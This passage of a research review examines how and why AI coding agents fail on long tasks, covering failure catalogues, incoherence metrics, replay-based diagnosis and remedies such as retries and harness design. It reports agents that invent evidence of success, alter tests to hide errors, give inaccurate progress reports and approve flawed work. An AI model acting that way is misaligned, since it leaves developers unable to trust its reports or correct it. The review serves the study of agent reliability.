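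Thrashing accounted for 10.5% of these failures in the shortest quarter of runs and 52.9% in the longest. This doesn't show that length causes thrashing, because an agent that keeps replacing its own edits will run for longer, and a short run may not contain the three edits that the definition requires. Spoiled fixes stayed at 10% to 11% whatever the length, so a filling context window is probably not their main cause.

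Task difficulty can also make long runs look worse than they are. *Failure as a Process* cites Mehtiyev and Assunção's analysis of 9,374 runs, in which the usual link between longer runs and failure reversed once they controlled for difficulty.

### Do long tasks fail in different ways?

Wang and colleagues built the HORIZON benchmark to find out which failures become more common as tasks get longer, and published the results in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* in April 2026. The tasks they extended cover the web, operating systems, databases and robotics, but not software projects. The operating-system tasks still resemble some of a coding agent's work. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 made 3,132 attempts, of which 1,995 failed, and an AI judge labelled the failures.

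HORIZON has seven categories of failure. Wang and colleagues expect four in short tasks too: problems with the environment, misunderstood instructions, false assumptions and planning errors. They consider the other three specific to long tasks. An agent may forget a constraint that is still in its context window, lose information that no longer fits there, or let an early error spread through later work.

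Planning errors were the most common failure for both GPT-5-mini (64.9%) and Claude Sonnet 4 (46.5%). Lost information accounted for 18.3% of GPT-5-mini's failures but only 2.2% of Claude's. Claude's failures more often involved the environment (32.5%) or misunderstood instructions (16.5%). One chart's caption gives the same numbers of failures but lists the models as the older GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

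Wang and colleagues say that planning and memory failures become dominant as tasks get longer. Their charts break failures down by domain and model, but none shows how the mix changes with task length. The results therefore support the claim that planning errors are common in these tasks, but not that their share grows. Only 0.1% of failures in the operating-system tasks were classified as spreading errors, and none were in the other domains. This is surprising for a study of long tasks. It may be because a judge can just as easily classify an early mistake that spreads as a planning error.

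Most of the failures in the refund example could happen in a five-step task, and some could happen in a single step. Albayaydh and colleagues describe agents that call functions that don't exist or give a tool the wrong kind of argument. Length matters more when a constraint disappears during compaction or an edit breaks something the agent built hours earlier.

There is still little detailed evidence about very long runs. According to *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), earlier research on failures mostly covered short and medium-length tasks. Its own runs went up to 200 steps but averaged only 28 on SWE-bench and 33 on Terminal-Bench.

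### Comparing the catalogues

Some researchers study the finished program instead of the run. DAPLab's *9 critical failure patterns of coding agents* (2026) sorts hundreds of failures into nine patterns, drawing on more than 15 applications built with five coding tools. Agents produced layouts that did not match the request, mishandled the application's state, broke business rules, confused database fields and misused outside services. They also left security holes, repeated code, lost track of larger codebases and hid errors from the user.

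In a journal application described by DAPLab, a button was supposed to summarize the day's entry. When the request failed, the agent's code recorded the error in a console that only developers normally open, so the user saw "Generating…" indefinitely. In another case, a shop was supposed to take 10% off orders over $40, but the agent might apply the discount only to individual items over $40. DAPLab doesn't report how often each kind of failure occurred.

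In a July 2026 synthesis of 27 papers, Albayaydh and colleagues collected more than 60 named types of error and grouped them into six clusters: tool use, planning, long tasks, coordination between agents, safety, and flaws in the benchmarks.

| Source | Categories | What it classifies | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Failure as a Process* | 9 causes, 5 later behaviours | Command-line runs | Seven from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 |
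| Kim and colleagues | 4 stages, with subtypes for wrong fixes | Bug fixes | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and five Qwen3 models |
| Feng and colleagues | 3 main reasons | Long programming tasks | Up to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex |
| Wang and colleagues | 7 | Web, system, database and robot tasks | GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 |
| DAPLab | 9 | Applications built by agents | Tools of November 2025, two of them using Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
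| Albayaydh and colleagues | 6 | Published research on agents | Various, in papers from 2023 to 2026 |

Several of these sources describe the same problems under different names. *Failure as a Process*, HORIZON and LongCLI-Bench all report agents misjudging the state of their environment. Nearly all the catalogues include missed requirements, described as a neglected specification, a misunderstood instruction, a broken business rule or a violated constraint. One study calls repetition "looping" and another calls it "thrashing".

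The percentages are much harder to compare. Planning errors make up about half or more of each model's failures in HORIZON, but *Failure as a Process* has no category for planning. If an agent starts rewriting the sales report without checking that the database records refunds, HORIZON could classify the failure as a planning error and *Failure as a Process* could classify it as an unchecked assumption. The results therefore differ partly because the two studies use different labels.

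Some catalogues also mix causes with symptoms. DAPLab lists repeated code separately from poor awareness of the codebase, although poor awareness may be why an agent rewrites a function that already exists. Albayaydh and colleagues define their long-task cluster by when failures appear and their planning cluster by what the agent did wrong. If an agent forgets a constraint at step 60, the failure could belong in either cluster.

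*Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (2026) avoids this problem by giving each failure two labels, one for what the agent did wrong and one for what was wrong with its answer. The tasks were questions about code, but the method would suit programming too. In the refund example, the symptom would be a report that shows zero refunds, and the possible causes would include a missed permission error and a false assumption about where the shop stores refunds.

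None of the six catalogues has a main category for agents weakening tests. The closest is fabricated success in *Failure as a Process*. The omission matters because an agent can make its own work look correct by changing a test. Benchmarks with hidden tests would usually expose a fault in the program, but they wouldn't record that the agent had altered a visible test to conceal it.

### Evidence on newer models

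None of the studies in the table tested GPT-6 Astra or the Claude Fable models, so the percentages in it may not describe the best agents of late 2026. Failure patterns differ a lot between models within one study, as they did for the two models in HORIZON. *Pairing Matters* (October 2026), which sorted 1,100 failed runs into five types, also found that the number and mix of failures varied by model.

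Newer models seem to break existing code less often. In LongCLI-Bench, the share of runs that broke at least one working feature fell from 30% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to 13% with GPT-5.3-Codex, while the overall pass rate rose only from 11.7% to 15.0%.

Records of ordinary use show a similar improvement, with two exceptions. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, published in May 2026, examined 20,574 real sessions for moments when developers objected to what the agent had done. These objections became less common over time, but constraint violations and inaccurate progress reports increased. About 90% of the problems created extra work for the developer or reduced their trust, without doing irreversible damage. But in 91% of the cases with a visible resolution, the developer had to correct the agent explicitly. This is much harder when the agent has worked alone overnight and reports that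 everything is finished than when the developer is watching the session.

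## Why are the failures hard to predict and explain?

A coding agent that fails a task once will usually fail it again, and the same is true of success, so researchers can often predict whether an agent will fail a task it has tried before. Predicting how a run will go wrong is harder, and establishing the cause is harder still.

Suppose an agent tries ten times to add refunds to the shop's monthly sales report, and all ten attempts fail. The eleventh will probably fail too. But the agent might have treated cents as dollars in four of the runs, assigned refunds to the wrong month in three, and broken the invoices in the other three. Even the four runs with wrong amounts could have different causes. In one, the agent may never have opened the database schema, and in another it may have read the schema and lost it during compaction. METR's data, in which 83% of sets of repeated runs either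 all succeeded or all failed, would record these as ten identical failures.

### Mistakes are a poor warning sign

Agents make many mistakes in runs that succeed, so seeing one doesn't help much in predicting failure. In *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran four open-weight DeepSeek and Qwen models in one harness on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. They used another model to extract 76,537 factual claims about the task and the code from the reasoning that each model wrote before acting. An AI agent then checked each claim against the original code and documentation. At least 9.6% were false.

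False claims appeared in 96.7% of the successful runs, and the two runs with the most false claims (128 each) both succeeded. Failed runs contained more false claims on average (25.2 compared with 17.9), but mainly because they contained more claims overall. The share of claims that were false was 0.9 to 2.1 percentage points higher in failed runs, depending on the model. Many false claims did no harm because the agent discovered the mistake in time or its patch didn't depend on the claim.

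Newer models solved more tasks but also made more false claims. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash made 60% more false claims than DeepSeek-V3.2, possibly because it reasoned about harder questions. These claims are also hard to spot, because most of those the researchers confirmed by hand misdescribed real code. Only 11.3% referred to something that didn't exist or was the wrong object.

### Bias, variance and incoherence

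When a model keeps failing at one task, does it make the same mistake each time? Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied this by dividing errors into bias and variance. A bathroom scale that always shows two kilograms too much has bias. A scale that is right on average but gives a different reading every time has variance. With squared errors, the two add up:

error = bias² + variance

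Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if a model gives the same wrong result every time, and approaches 1 if its errors are scattered around the right answer. Hägele and colleagues asked whether very capable AI systems would fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal, which would appear as bias, or by behaving erratically, in ways that resemble industrial accidents.

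They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, questions about AI safety, and the 500 bug-fixing tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They also trained small models to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function.

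Errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. On SWE-bench, o3-mini's incoherence started lowest of the models tested but rose fastest. Model size had no consistent effect. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones incoherence tended to rise with size, although the trend was noisy. Among the imitation optimisers, larger models reduced bias faster than variance, which means they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

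### Why a pass/fail score cannot show erratic failure

Count a success as 1 and a failure as 0, and suppose that an agent succeeds with probability p. Its average result is p, and the target is always 1, so

bias² = (1 − p)²

variance = p(1 − p)

error = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p) = 1 − p

incoherence = p(1 − p) / (1 − p) = p

For a single task, incoherence therefore equals the success rate. If an agent succeeds in three runs out of ten, its squared bias is 0.49, its variance is 0.21 and its incoherence is 0.3. These numbers are the same whether the seven failures share one bug or have seven different ones. In the refund example, where all ten runs failed, incoherence would be zero, just as it would be if the agent had made the same mistake ten times.

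Hägele and colleagues partly avoid this problem on SWE-bench by scoring each unit test separately. The table compares two imaginary agents on a task with ten tests. Both fail exactly one test in every run, so neither completes the task.

| | Always fails the same test | Fails a random test each time |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Squared bias | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Variance | 0 | 0.09 |
| Incoherence, by test | 0 | 0.9 |
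| Incoherence, pass/fail | 0 | 0 |

The solution is only partial because each test is still scored pass/fail, so two runs that fail a test for unrelated reasons look identical. A rare accident can also dominate the result. Suppose a task has one target test, which the agent never passes, and 100 tests of existing features. In 29 of 30 runs the agent submits the same harmless but useless patch, and in the other run its patch stops the program from starting, so every test fails. That one run raises incoherence from 0 to about 0.74. Hägele and colleagues also scored runs that reached 250 messages or one hour as if the agent had changed nothing, so very different unfinished runs could count as the same result.

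### Objections to the Hot Mess paper

Several critics on the forum LessWrong objected to the word "incoherence". In ordinary language, an incoherent agent wanders or works against itself. Under the paper's definition, a program that always prints the same wrong answer is perfectly coherent. A model that rarely fails can still be highly incoherent if its few errors vary. A coding agent that pursues one clear plan in each run could also score high on incoherence if it chose a different wrong plan every time.

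One of the paper's authors agreed that the term "incoherence" had caused confusion. In their revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues now use "error incoherence" and explain that the figure describes the make-up of errors, not how common they are. They compared separate attempts and did not examine whether the mistakes within a single run resembled one another, so high incoherence on long coding tasks is not evidence that agents lose track of their goal partway through.

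Critics also argued that difficulty could explain the link between length and incoherence, because harder questions make models reason for longer and produce more varied mistakes. In coding, more failures alone can't explain the link. With squared errors, incoherence can't exceed the average pass rate on the tests, so more failures lower its maximum. Yet on SWE-bench, failures and incoherence both rose with the number of actions. Difficulty could still contribute, because harder tasks may allow a wider variety of mistakes.

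To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question into a shorter half and a longer half. The longer attempts were much more incoherent, even though accuracy was similar. They found the same pattern on SWE-bench when they split the runs by number of actions. One critic replied that a long chain of reasoning can plausibly lead to more of the possible answers than a short one, whatever the model. The split rules out differences between questions as the cause of the incoherence, but it doesn't show that extra reasoning causes erratic answers.

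Another result in the paper suggests that longer reasoning doesn't itself cause incoherence. A larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. As with thrashing, a run may grow longer because the agent is already in trouble.

Another objection was that the paper exaggerated the effect of model size, since incoherence stayed level or fell as models grew in most of its comparisons. The blog post now calls the relationship inconsistent, which fits the results better than the abstract's emphasis on larger models being more incoherent.

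One critic argued that incoherence combines failures with different causes: the agent lost information, never looked for it, or had it and still chose badly. In the refund job, for example, the agent renames a field in the public API at step 60. If a reminder at step 59 to leave the API alone prevents the change, the agent had probably lost track of that instruction. The critic predicted that lost information would explain most incoherence in long runs, but did not test this.

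### Why the cause is hard to find

The studies of when failure begins found that the mistake that ruins a run often comes many steps before anything looks wrong. In one run by Wang, Huang and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.2 added a function to reject invalid settings for Redis, a data store. The model assumed the program would call the function when loading its configuration. But the program checked only the top-level sections, so the function never ran. Nothing crashed, and the new code looked correct to anyone who didn't trace how the program loaded its settings.

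The agent's own account may not help explain a failure, because *Failure as a Process* found that agents sometimes invent evidence of success once a run can no longer succeed. The reasoning an agent writes before each action is more useful, but companies usually hide it for their commercial models, so Wang, Huang and colleagues used only open-weight models. Even visible reasoning may not match what the model computed.

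A failure can also involve both the model and the harness. If the harness removes a test log during compaction and the model then guesses what the log contained, one researcher might blame the compaction and another the guess. Testing several models in the same harness helps researchers compare the models, but it can't show which failures a different harness would have prevented. The horizon residual doesn't identify a cause either.

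Some failures also require two mistakes. Suppose the agent treats cents as dollars, then changes the test that would have exposed the error. The report would have been right if the agent had read the amounts correctly, and the agent would have seen the error and could have fixed it if it had left the test alone. Each mistake therefore seems 100% responsible when judged separately, which makes the total 200%.

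*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) divides the blame using Shapley values, a method from game theory. The method averages each step's contribution to the failure across all combinations of the other steps, which would give each of the two mistakes half the blame. In an artificial example with a known answer, the method assigned 0.44 and 0.45 to the two responsible steps and almost nothing to a third, irrelevant one. Real runs are harder because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of steps, so the method has to sample them.

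### How reliable are failure labels?

Researchers who read the same failed run often disagree about what went wrong. HORIZON's seven failure categories can overlap, and Wang and colleagues say that one run may involve a forgotten constraint, a false assumption and accumulated earlier errors. When they gave an example run a single label, they chose the most immediate cause. A run in which the agent forgot a constraint and therefore made a bad plan could then be labeled only as a planning failure.

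To check the labels, two experts independently labelled 40 failed runs. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.61. Kappa corrects for agreement that would happen by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters because two people who label most failures as planning errors will often agree even if neither has read the runs carefully. If chance agreement were 40%, for example, a kappa of 0.61 would mean that the experts agreed on about 31 of the 40 runs.

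Wang and colleagues compared the AI judge that labelled HORIZON's 1,995 failures with one human annotator on 40 runs and found a kappa of 0.84, higher than the experts'. If chance agreement was the same as for the experts, about 36 of the 40 labels matched. The higher kappa doesn't show that the judge was more accurate than the experts, because it may have applied the categories the same way as that annotator. The sample is also small, so under the same assumption, the experts' true kappa could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.8.

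People seem to agree more on narrower questions. When two researchers on the false-claims study independently marked the false claims in two runs, their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.88. It is easier to decide whether a statement about code is false than whether planning or memory caused a failure.

AI models also disagree about what caused a failure. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) asked 13 models to identify the decisive step in 62 failed runs. On average, two models chose the same step only 62% of the time. When GPT-6 Luna diagnosed the runs twice, it chose the same step both times in 74% of them.

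Agreement with human labels is not a reliable test of understanding either. Shah reports that the best AI judges on Who&When, a 2025 benchmark, identified the labelled step only about 14% of the time. But Canale and Soulis cite another study of such benchmarks, in which a judge could match the labels 67% to 96% of the time by always choosing the last step, without reading the runs.

### What replaying a run can establish

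Researchers can test a suspected cause of failure by replaying part of a failed run. They restore the files and conversation to an intermediate point, change only the suspected cause, and let the same agent continue. If the agent then succeeds more often, the change made a difference.

Testing a correction requires a control, because an agent may succeed on a second try without any correction. When Canale and Soulis restarted failed runs at a random step and repeated the agent's original action, 27.7% of the new attempts succeeded. They therefore compared each correction with a "placebo", in which the agent repeated its original action at the same point and continued from there. They ran each version five times.

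The tasks came from a simulated online shop, where agents handled refunds, product recalls and stock, so the results may not carry over to programming. Grok 4.7's corrections raised success the most of the 13 models', by 51.3 percentage points over the placebo, but the differences between models were too small to rank them reliably. For five of the 62 failures, no model found a correction that worked.

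In one 44-step run, an agent sent a customer an incomplete email about compensation for late deliveries. The models proposed corrections at three different steps.

| Step changed | New action | Successes with the new action | Successes with the original action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | Look up a particular order | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 42 | Change the amount of a refund | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| 43 | Send a different email | 4 or 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

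Nine models chose step 43, but the order lookup at step 34 also seemed to help. Five attempts are too few to be sure that it did. A successful correction shows that the run could still be saved at that point, but doesn't prove that the failure began there. For example, if an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40, either making it read the policy or correcting the payment could save the run.

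Some methods set a lower standard for calling a step a cause. *CausalFlow* (2026) does so if at least one of several replacements for the step leads to success. If each attempt had a 27.7% chance of succeeding regardless of the replacement, at least one of five would succeed about 80% of the time.

Replay also repeats everything after the chosen step, which can make a harmless step look like the cause of the failure. Suppose an agent makes its fatal mistake at step 20. Restarting at step 3 gives it another chance at step 20, so success may rise even if step 3 was harmless. To address this, Shah looks for the latest step at which trying again still makes a clear difference. After that step, the agent is almost certain to fail. Researchers need many continuations to estimate this, because hosted models can answer the same prompt differently even with their randomness set to zero. They also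 have to undo outside effects such as sent emails, a problem Shah's demonstrations avoid by using simulated tools.

A model that can explain a failure afterwards can't always prevent it. Canale and Soulis also had models supervise runs live, without knowing which would fail. GPT-6.1 Sol's corrections raised success by 45.2 points when it had seen the whole failed run, but by only 30.6 points when it intervened during the run. During live supervision, it often stepped in too early by making the agent read something, and the agent could still repeat its mistake later. The other three models tested both ways showed no clear difference.

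Wang, Huang and colleagues used replay on programming tasks, after tracing 127 of 188 incorrect patches to at least one false claim in the agent's reasoning. They restored each run to the point just before the agent submitted its patch, told the agent the correct fact, and asked it to revise the patch. The agent fixed the related defect in 89.0% of cases. This is good evidence that the agent could write the right code once it knew the fact, but weaker evidence that the false belief caused the defect, because the correction also told the agent where to look.

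Only 11.5% of the individual corrections led to a patch that passed all the tests. Correcting every identified claim in a run hardly helped more, with 22 of the 188 failed runs then passing. Many patches had other defects, and some corrections didn't change the test results. So even a correct explanation of one defect may explain only part of why a run failed.

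## Which remedies let agents finish longer tasks, and what do they reveal about the causes?

Of the remedies researchers have measured, giving agents detailed test feedback and letting them try again has produced the largest gains. In one benchmark, it let agents complete up to 12 times as many rounds of changes before failing. Agents can evidently fix many of the mistakes that end long runs once they know what is wrong. The evidence for notes, fresh sessions and teams of agents comes mostly from developers' accounts of a few projects. Some of these aids became unnecessary when a better model came out.

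### What one retry is worth

As in the earlier example of ten bugs, an agent that gets each of ten stages right 90% of the time completes the whole job 35% of the time. If a checker detects every faulty stage and the agent can retry each one once, a stage fails only when both attempts fail. If the two attempts are independent, that happens 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), so the agent completes all ten stages about 90% of the time (0.99^10).

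Real checkers miss some faults, and real agents repeat some mistakes. If the checker notices a share c of the faulty stages, and a second attempt succeeds with probability r, the chance of getting a stage right is

0.9 + 0.1 × c × r

| Checker | Second attempt | One stage | Ten stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 90% | 35% |
| Notices every fault | Independent of the first | 99% | 90% |
| Misses 30% of faults | Independent of the first | 96.3% | 69% |
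| Notices every fault | Repeats the mistake half the time | 94.5% | 57% |
| Misses 30% of faults | Repeats the mistake half the time | 93.2% | 49% |

With both flaws, the retry achieves about a quarter of its ideal gain. The last row is probably closer to ordinary programming than the second, because when METR ran one agent repeatedly on the same task, the runs usually either all succeeded or all failed.

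Making several attempts and picking the best has similar weaknesses. *Harness^2* (2026) describes a method that refines a harness and chooses among candidate results. The method beat its starting harness by 7.4 to 9.4 points in three kinds of work but made some results worse. In one coding task, it chose an output that scored 55 over one that scored 95. In other tasks, a false premise spread from one candidate to the rest, so more candidates didn't help.

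### A hundred rounds of changes to one program

*StaminaBench* (Sobal, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how long agents can keep modifying one program before they break it. The agent first writes a server that stores two or three kinds of record, such as users with names and balances. It then receives up to 100 requests, each combining five changes, such as renaming a field, deleting a kind of record or adding a count of users. A "turn" here is one request and everything the agent does in response, which can take many steps.

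The benchmark keeps an exact description of what the server should do, updates it with each change, and generates new tests from it without using a language model. The tests only send requests to the server and check the replies, so the agent can organise its code however it likes. The agent never sees the tests, but a file in its folder contains all the information needed to pass them. The sequence ends when the agent fails a turn and has no retries left. Stronger agents ended up with programs of about 6,000 lines.

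Seven open-weight models each attempted 20 such sequences in up to four of six harnesses. Without retries, the best pairing, GLM-5 in mini-SWE-agent, passed an average of 6.2 turns, counting the first version of the server. Devstral 2 averaged 0.7 turns in the OpenCode harness, so it often failed on the first version. A common mistake was to accept an empty value in a field where the instructions forbade one. Sobal and colleagues suspect that agents attend less to instructions as the context grows. That can't be the main reason for failures in the first turn or two, when the context contains little history.

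Allowing two retries per turn improved the results for all 26 pairings of model and harness, but the gain depended on the feedback the agent received after a failure. In OpenCode, GLM-5 passed 4.5 turns without retries, 10.7 when it was told only that some test had failed, and 57.0 when it received the error messages. For Qwen3.5-122B, withholding the error messages lowered the average from 39.4 turns to 2.8.

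A rough calculation shows how far GLM-5's retries were from independent. If it were equally likely to fail at every turn, its average of 4.5 turns would imply a failure rate of about 18% per turn. Two independent retries would cut that to 0.6%, and the agent would get through about 75 of the 101 turns. By the same arithmetic, the actual retries rescued about half of the failed turns when the agent knew only that something was wrong, and about 93% when it saw the error messages. These percentages are approximate because the failure rate probably rises as the server becomes more complicated.

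The gain suggests that most first failures came from errors that GLM-5 could repair but had not noticed. It doesn't show that GLM-5 could have found them alone, because a detailed message reveals part of what the hidden test expects. Users also seldom have a complete set of tests for a feature they have just requested. More attempts didn't remove the limit either, as the stronger models improved over the first five and then levelled off.

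The study covers only one kind of program and no commercial models. Sobal and colleagues estimated that testing GPT-5.5 in a single harness would cost about $22,700.

### Plans and notes outside the context window

If agents fail because they forget what they have done, a written record should help. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (November 2025) compares the problem to a software project whose engineers work in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the previous one. In its solution, an "initializer" agent first sets up the project. A coding agent then makes limited progress in each of a series of sessions and leaves clear records for the next.

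According to a conference account by AI Engineer (2026), the initializer turns a request such as "build a Slack clone" into a list of features, a progress file, a Git repository and a setup script. Each feature is marked as passing or failing its tests, which makes it harder for a later session to declare the job finished too early. Some developers do the same by hand. In UW PLSE's *Autoformalizing Double Rounding* (2026), a researcher had Claude keep a to-do list in a file so it could track its progress after compaction.

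The strongest evidence that external records help comes from mathematics. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents set out to rewrite the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Anthropic reports that the first attempts failed because the agents "quickly lost track of the project's state" and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that links each theorem to the smaller theorems it depends on. Agents could look up which unproved pieces were ready to work on. DAPLab (2026) adds that agents duplicated one another's work without this shared graph of dependencies.

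The failed attempts and the successful one therefore differed in what the agents could look up about the project. But Prove2Me also made Lean's checks faster and let agents search for existing theorems in ordinary language, so the graph may explain only part of the success.

Like a compaction summary, a progress note can leave out something that later work needs. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a system that avoids this by storing the complete record of a run outside the context window, where the agent can reread any part of it, such as the moments before a particular edit. Anthropic reports that the redesign made responses start sooner but gives no success rates, so the benefit for long tasks remains unmeasured.

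### Fresh sessions and context folding

A context reset goes further than compaction because the harness ends the conversation and starts a new agent with a written handoff from the old one. In a post on harness design, Anthropic says that Claude Sonnet 4.5 needed resets because it began wrapping up its work as it approached what it took to be its context limit. The company's engineers call this "context anxiety". Compaction freed up plenty of space but did not stop the behavior.

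When the engineers ran Claude Opus 4.5 in the same harness, it no longer stopped early, and the resets had become "dead weight". Some premature endings were therefore specific to one model, and a full context window doesn't necessarily cause them. This is the engineers' own observation, and they published no figures for it.

Resets also can't repair code. In *ChainSWE*, starting a new conversation for each bug made hardly any difference. Clearing old text helps more when the context window is very small. In Lewis's small-window experiment, the revised harness also raised the average share of target tests passed from 28% to 49%, and it helped three other models without adjustment.

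Context folding applies the idea to one part of a task at a time. The agent opens a side branch for a subtask, such as finding the function that sets a report's date range, and brings only a short result back to the main conversation. AI Engineer describes a related technique in which the model writes a small program that makes a series of tool calls and returns only the result that matters.

Both techniques should help if clutter is causing the agent to fail, but they could make a wrong answer harder to correct. If the search returns the wrong function, the main conversation no longer contains the evidence that would expose the mistake.

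### Separate agents for planning, building and checking

Anthropic's next design, which InfoQ (2026) covered in April, used three agents. A planner expanded a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. A generator built one feature at a time, and an evaluator clicked through the running program as a user would. Before each feature, the generator and evaluator agreed in writing on what would count as finished. For the level editor in a game-making program, this agreement had 27 criteria.

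The engineers compared this system with a single agent, using Opus 4.5 for both. The single agent produced a game maker that looked plausible, but the game ignored the player's controls. The three-agent version produced a playable game, though it had rough physics and a wall that blocked the player's way. The three-agent version cost more than 20 times as much. This was one comparison, and the specification, the checking and the amount of computation all changed together, so it can't show that dividing the work caused the improvement.

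The evaluator's logs give more specific evidence that poor checking is one cause. Agents tended to praise their own work, even when it was mediocre. A separate evaluator was also lenient at first, finding real faults but then justifying approval anyway. It became strict enough to catch errors worth fixing after several rounds of changes to its prompt. Adding a second agent therefore doesn't guarantee an independent judgment, but it is easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make an agent critical of its own work.

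When Opus 4.6 came out, the engineers removed parts of the system one by one. The new model could work on a music program for more than two hours without dividing the work into separate features. The evaluator still found missing functions, including an audio recording button that recorded nothing, but on easier jobs it had become an unnecessary expense. The planner remained useful because the generator attempted too little without it.

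Dividing work among agents creates its own problems. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when each treats the others like tools, with a defined input and output, but have trouble working together as long-lived equals. The engineer Adron Hall reached a similar conclusion from practice. His *Long-running coding agents* (2026) recommends dividing a job at a point where a decision has been made, such as between design and implementation, and limiting how many agents edit at once. Giving each agent its own copy of the files doesn't help if two agents change the same database, and handing off a small edit can take more effort than making it.

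### Is the harness or the model the bottleneck?

Lynch argues that models keep improving while the software around them stays bad. When he added passphrases to a file-sharing program, OpenCode divided the work into ten subtasks and did them one after another. Another time, he left an agent with a long task overnight, but it stopped after two minutes to ask what to call a Git branch and waited until morning for an answer.

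Most of his examples are about wasted time and money, not about the harness making the program wrong. The overnight stall did ruin a long run, but it is hard to say how much of that failure was due to the harness and how much to the model, since a better harness could have supplied a default name or a better model could have chosen one.

StaminaBench partly supports Lynch. With retries and detailed feedback, GLM-5 passed 57.0 turns in OpenCode but only 15.1 in mini-SWE-agent, and strong models' results differed by up to sixfold between their best and worst harnesses. Software faults caused some of these gaps. OpenHands raised an error whenever an agent sent the same message four times in a row, and the error, which occurred in 13 of GLM-5's 20 sequences, blocked every later request. But weaker models failed early in every harness, so a good harness did not make up for a weak model.

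On single bug fixes, the harness makes little difference. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and repeated many of the runs unchanged. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, switching harnesses changed the result on 13% of tasks in the median comparison, the same share as rerunning the same agent. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of these tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode.

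There were exceptions. On the larger set of easier tasks, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses, apparently because OpenCode did not continue answers cut off at the output limit. On the hardest tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) also found that the harness's effect depends on the model. Nanobot scored 10.3 points below the best of seven harnesses with one model and 2.1 points below with another.

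Liu and Han cite a benchmark in which twelve models in one harness differed by 16.8 points, while five harnesses with one model differed by 4.9. The choice of model therefore usually matters more for single tasks, but the harness probably matters more in long runs, where even a rare fault has many chances to occur.

Improving a harness for a particular model can still help a lot. In *Self-Harness* (2026), an automatic procedure revised the harness for each of three models. GLM-5's success rate rose from 42.9% to 57.1% on Terminal-Bench tasks held out from that process, but only from 48.5% to 50.0% on held-out SWE-bench tasks.

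### What better training might fix

Agents may also fail at long tasks because they were trained on too few of them. Opus 4.6, unlike Opus 4.5, did not need its work divided into single features, which would fit this explanation. But a new release changes many things at once, so the comparison doesn't show that training on longer tasks caused the improvement. A better test would be to train two copies of a model with the same amount of computation, one on short tasks and one on long tasks, and compare them on both.

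Training can also teach a model habits that suit only one harness. Liu and Han cite a study in which models fine-tuned on runs from one harness lost as much as 29 points when run in another. The original models' scores varied much less between harnesses. A gain from training on long runs would therefore need testing in a harness not used in training.

### Why enormous proofs succeeded

Teams of agents have finished several mathematical projects far larger than most programs.

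| | Fermat, first run | Fermat, second run | Finite simple groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Anthropic | Anthropic | Axiom Math |
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 | Dozens |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours | 24 days |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | About 1.9 million | 43.1 million |
| Human direction | Occasional remarks on priorities | None during the run | Staff directed the agents |

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes the second Fermat run, which replaced Prove2Me with general tools, mainly Git and a shared database where agents claimed tasks and left notes. One agent led 999 helpers. The harness reminded the leader 19 times how much time remained and encouraged it to continue. Each agent had its own virtual machine, because more than half of the earlier runs with 100 agents on one machine had run out of memory, disk space or processing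 power.

This run used a third as many output tokens as the first, which suggests that agents still need a shared record but can manage with a less specialised one. The two runs aren't directly comparable, because the second team used a newer model and received 60 statements to prove, including the main milestones, and 47 lemmas from the first proof.

Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes the third project, which classifies the basic building blocks of finite groups. The original proof runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026) reports that in FormaTheoria, a separate effort at part of the same classification, the longest chain of dependent results had 458 levels. If an agent got each level right 99% of the time and nothing caught its errors, it would complete such a chain about 1% of the time.

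Lean prevents that decline by rejecting any proof with an invalid step. Later proofs therefore can't rely on a faulty one, and the agent gets an error message and can try again. This is close to the perfect checker in the earlier calculation, except that agents can retry many times. FormaTheoria also recorded failed routes so that agents would not repeat them, and ran independent parts in parallel, which made the work 4.2 times faster.

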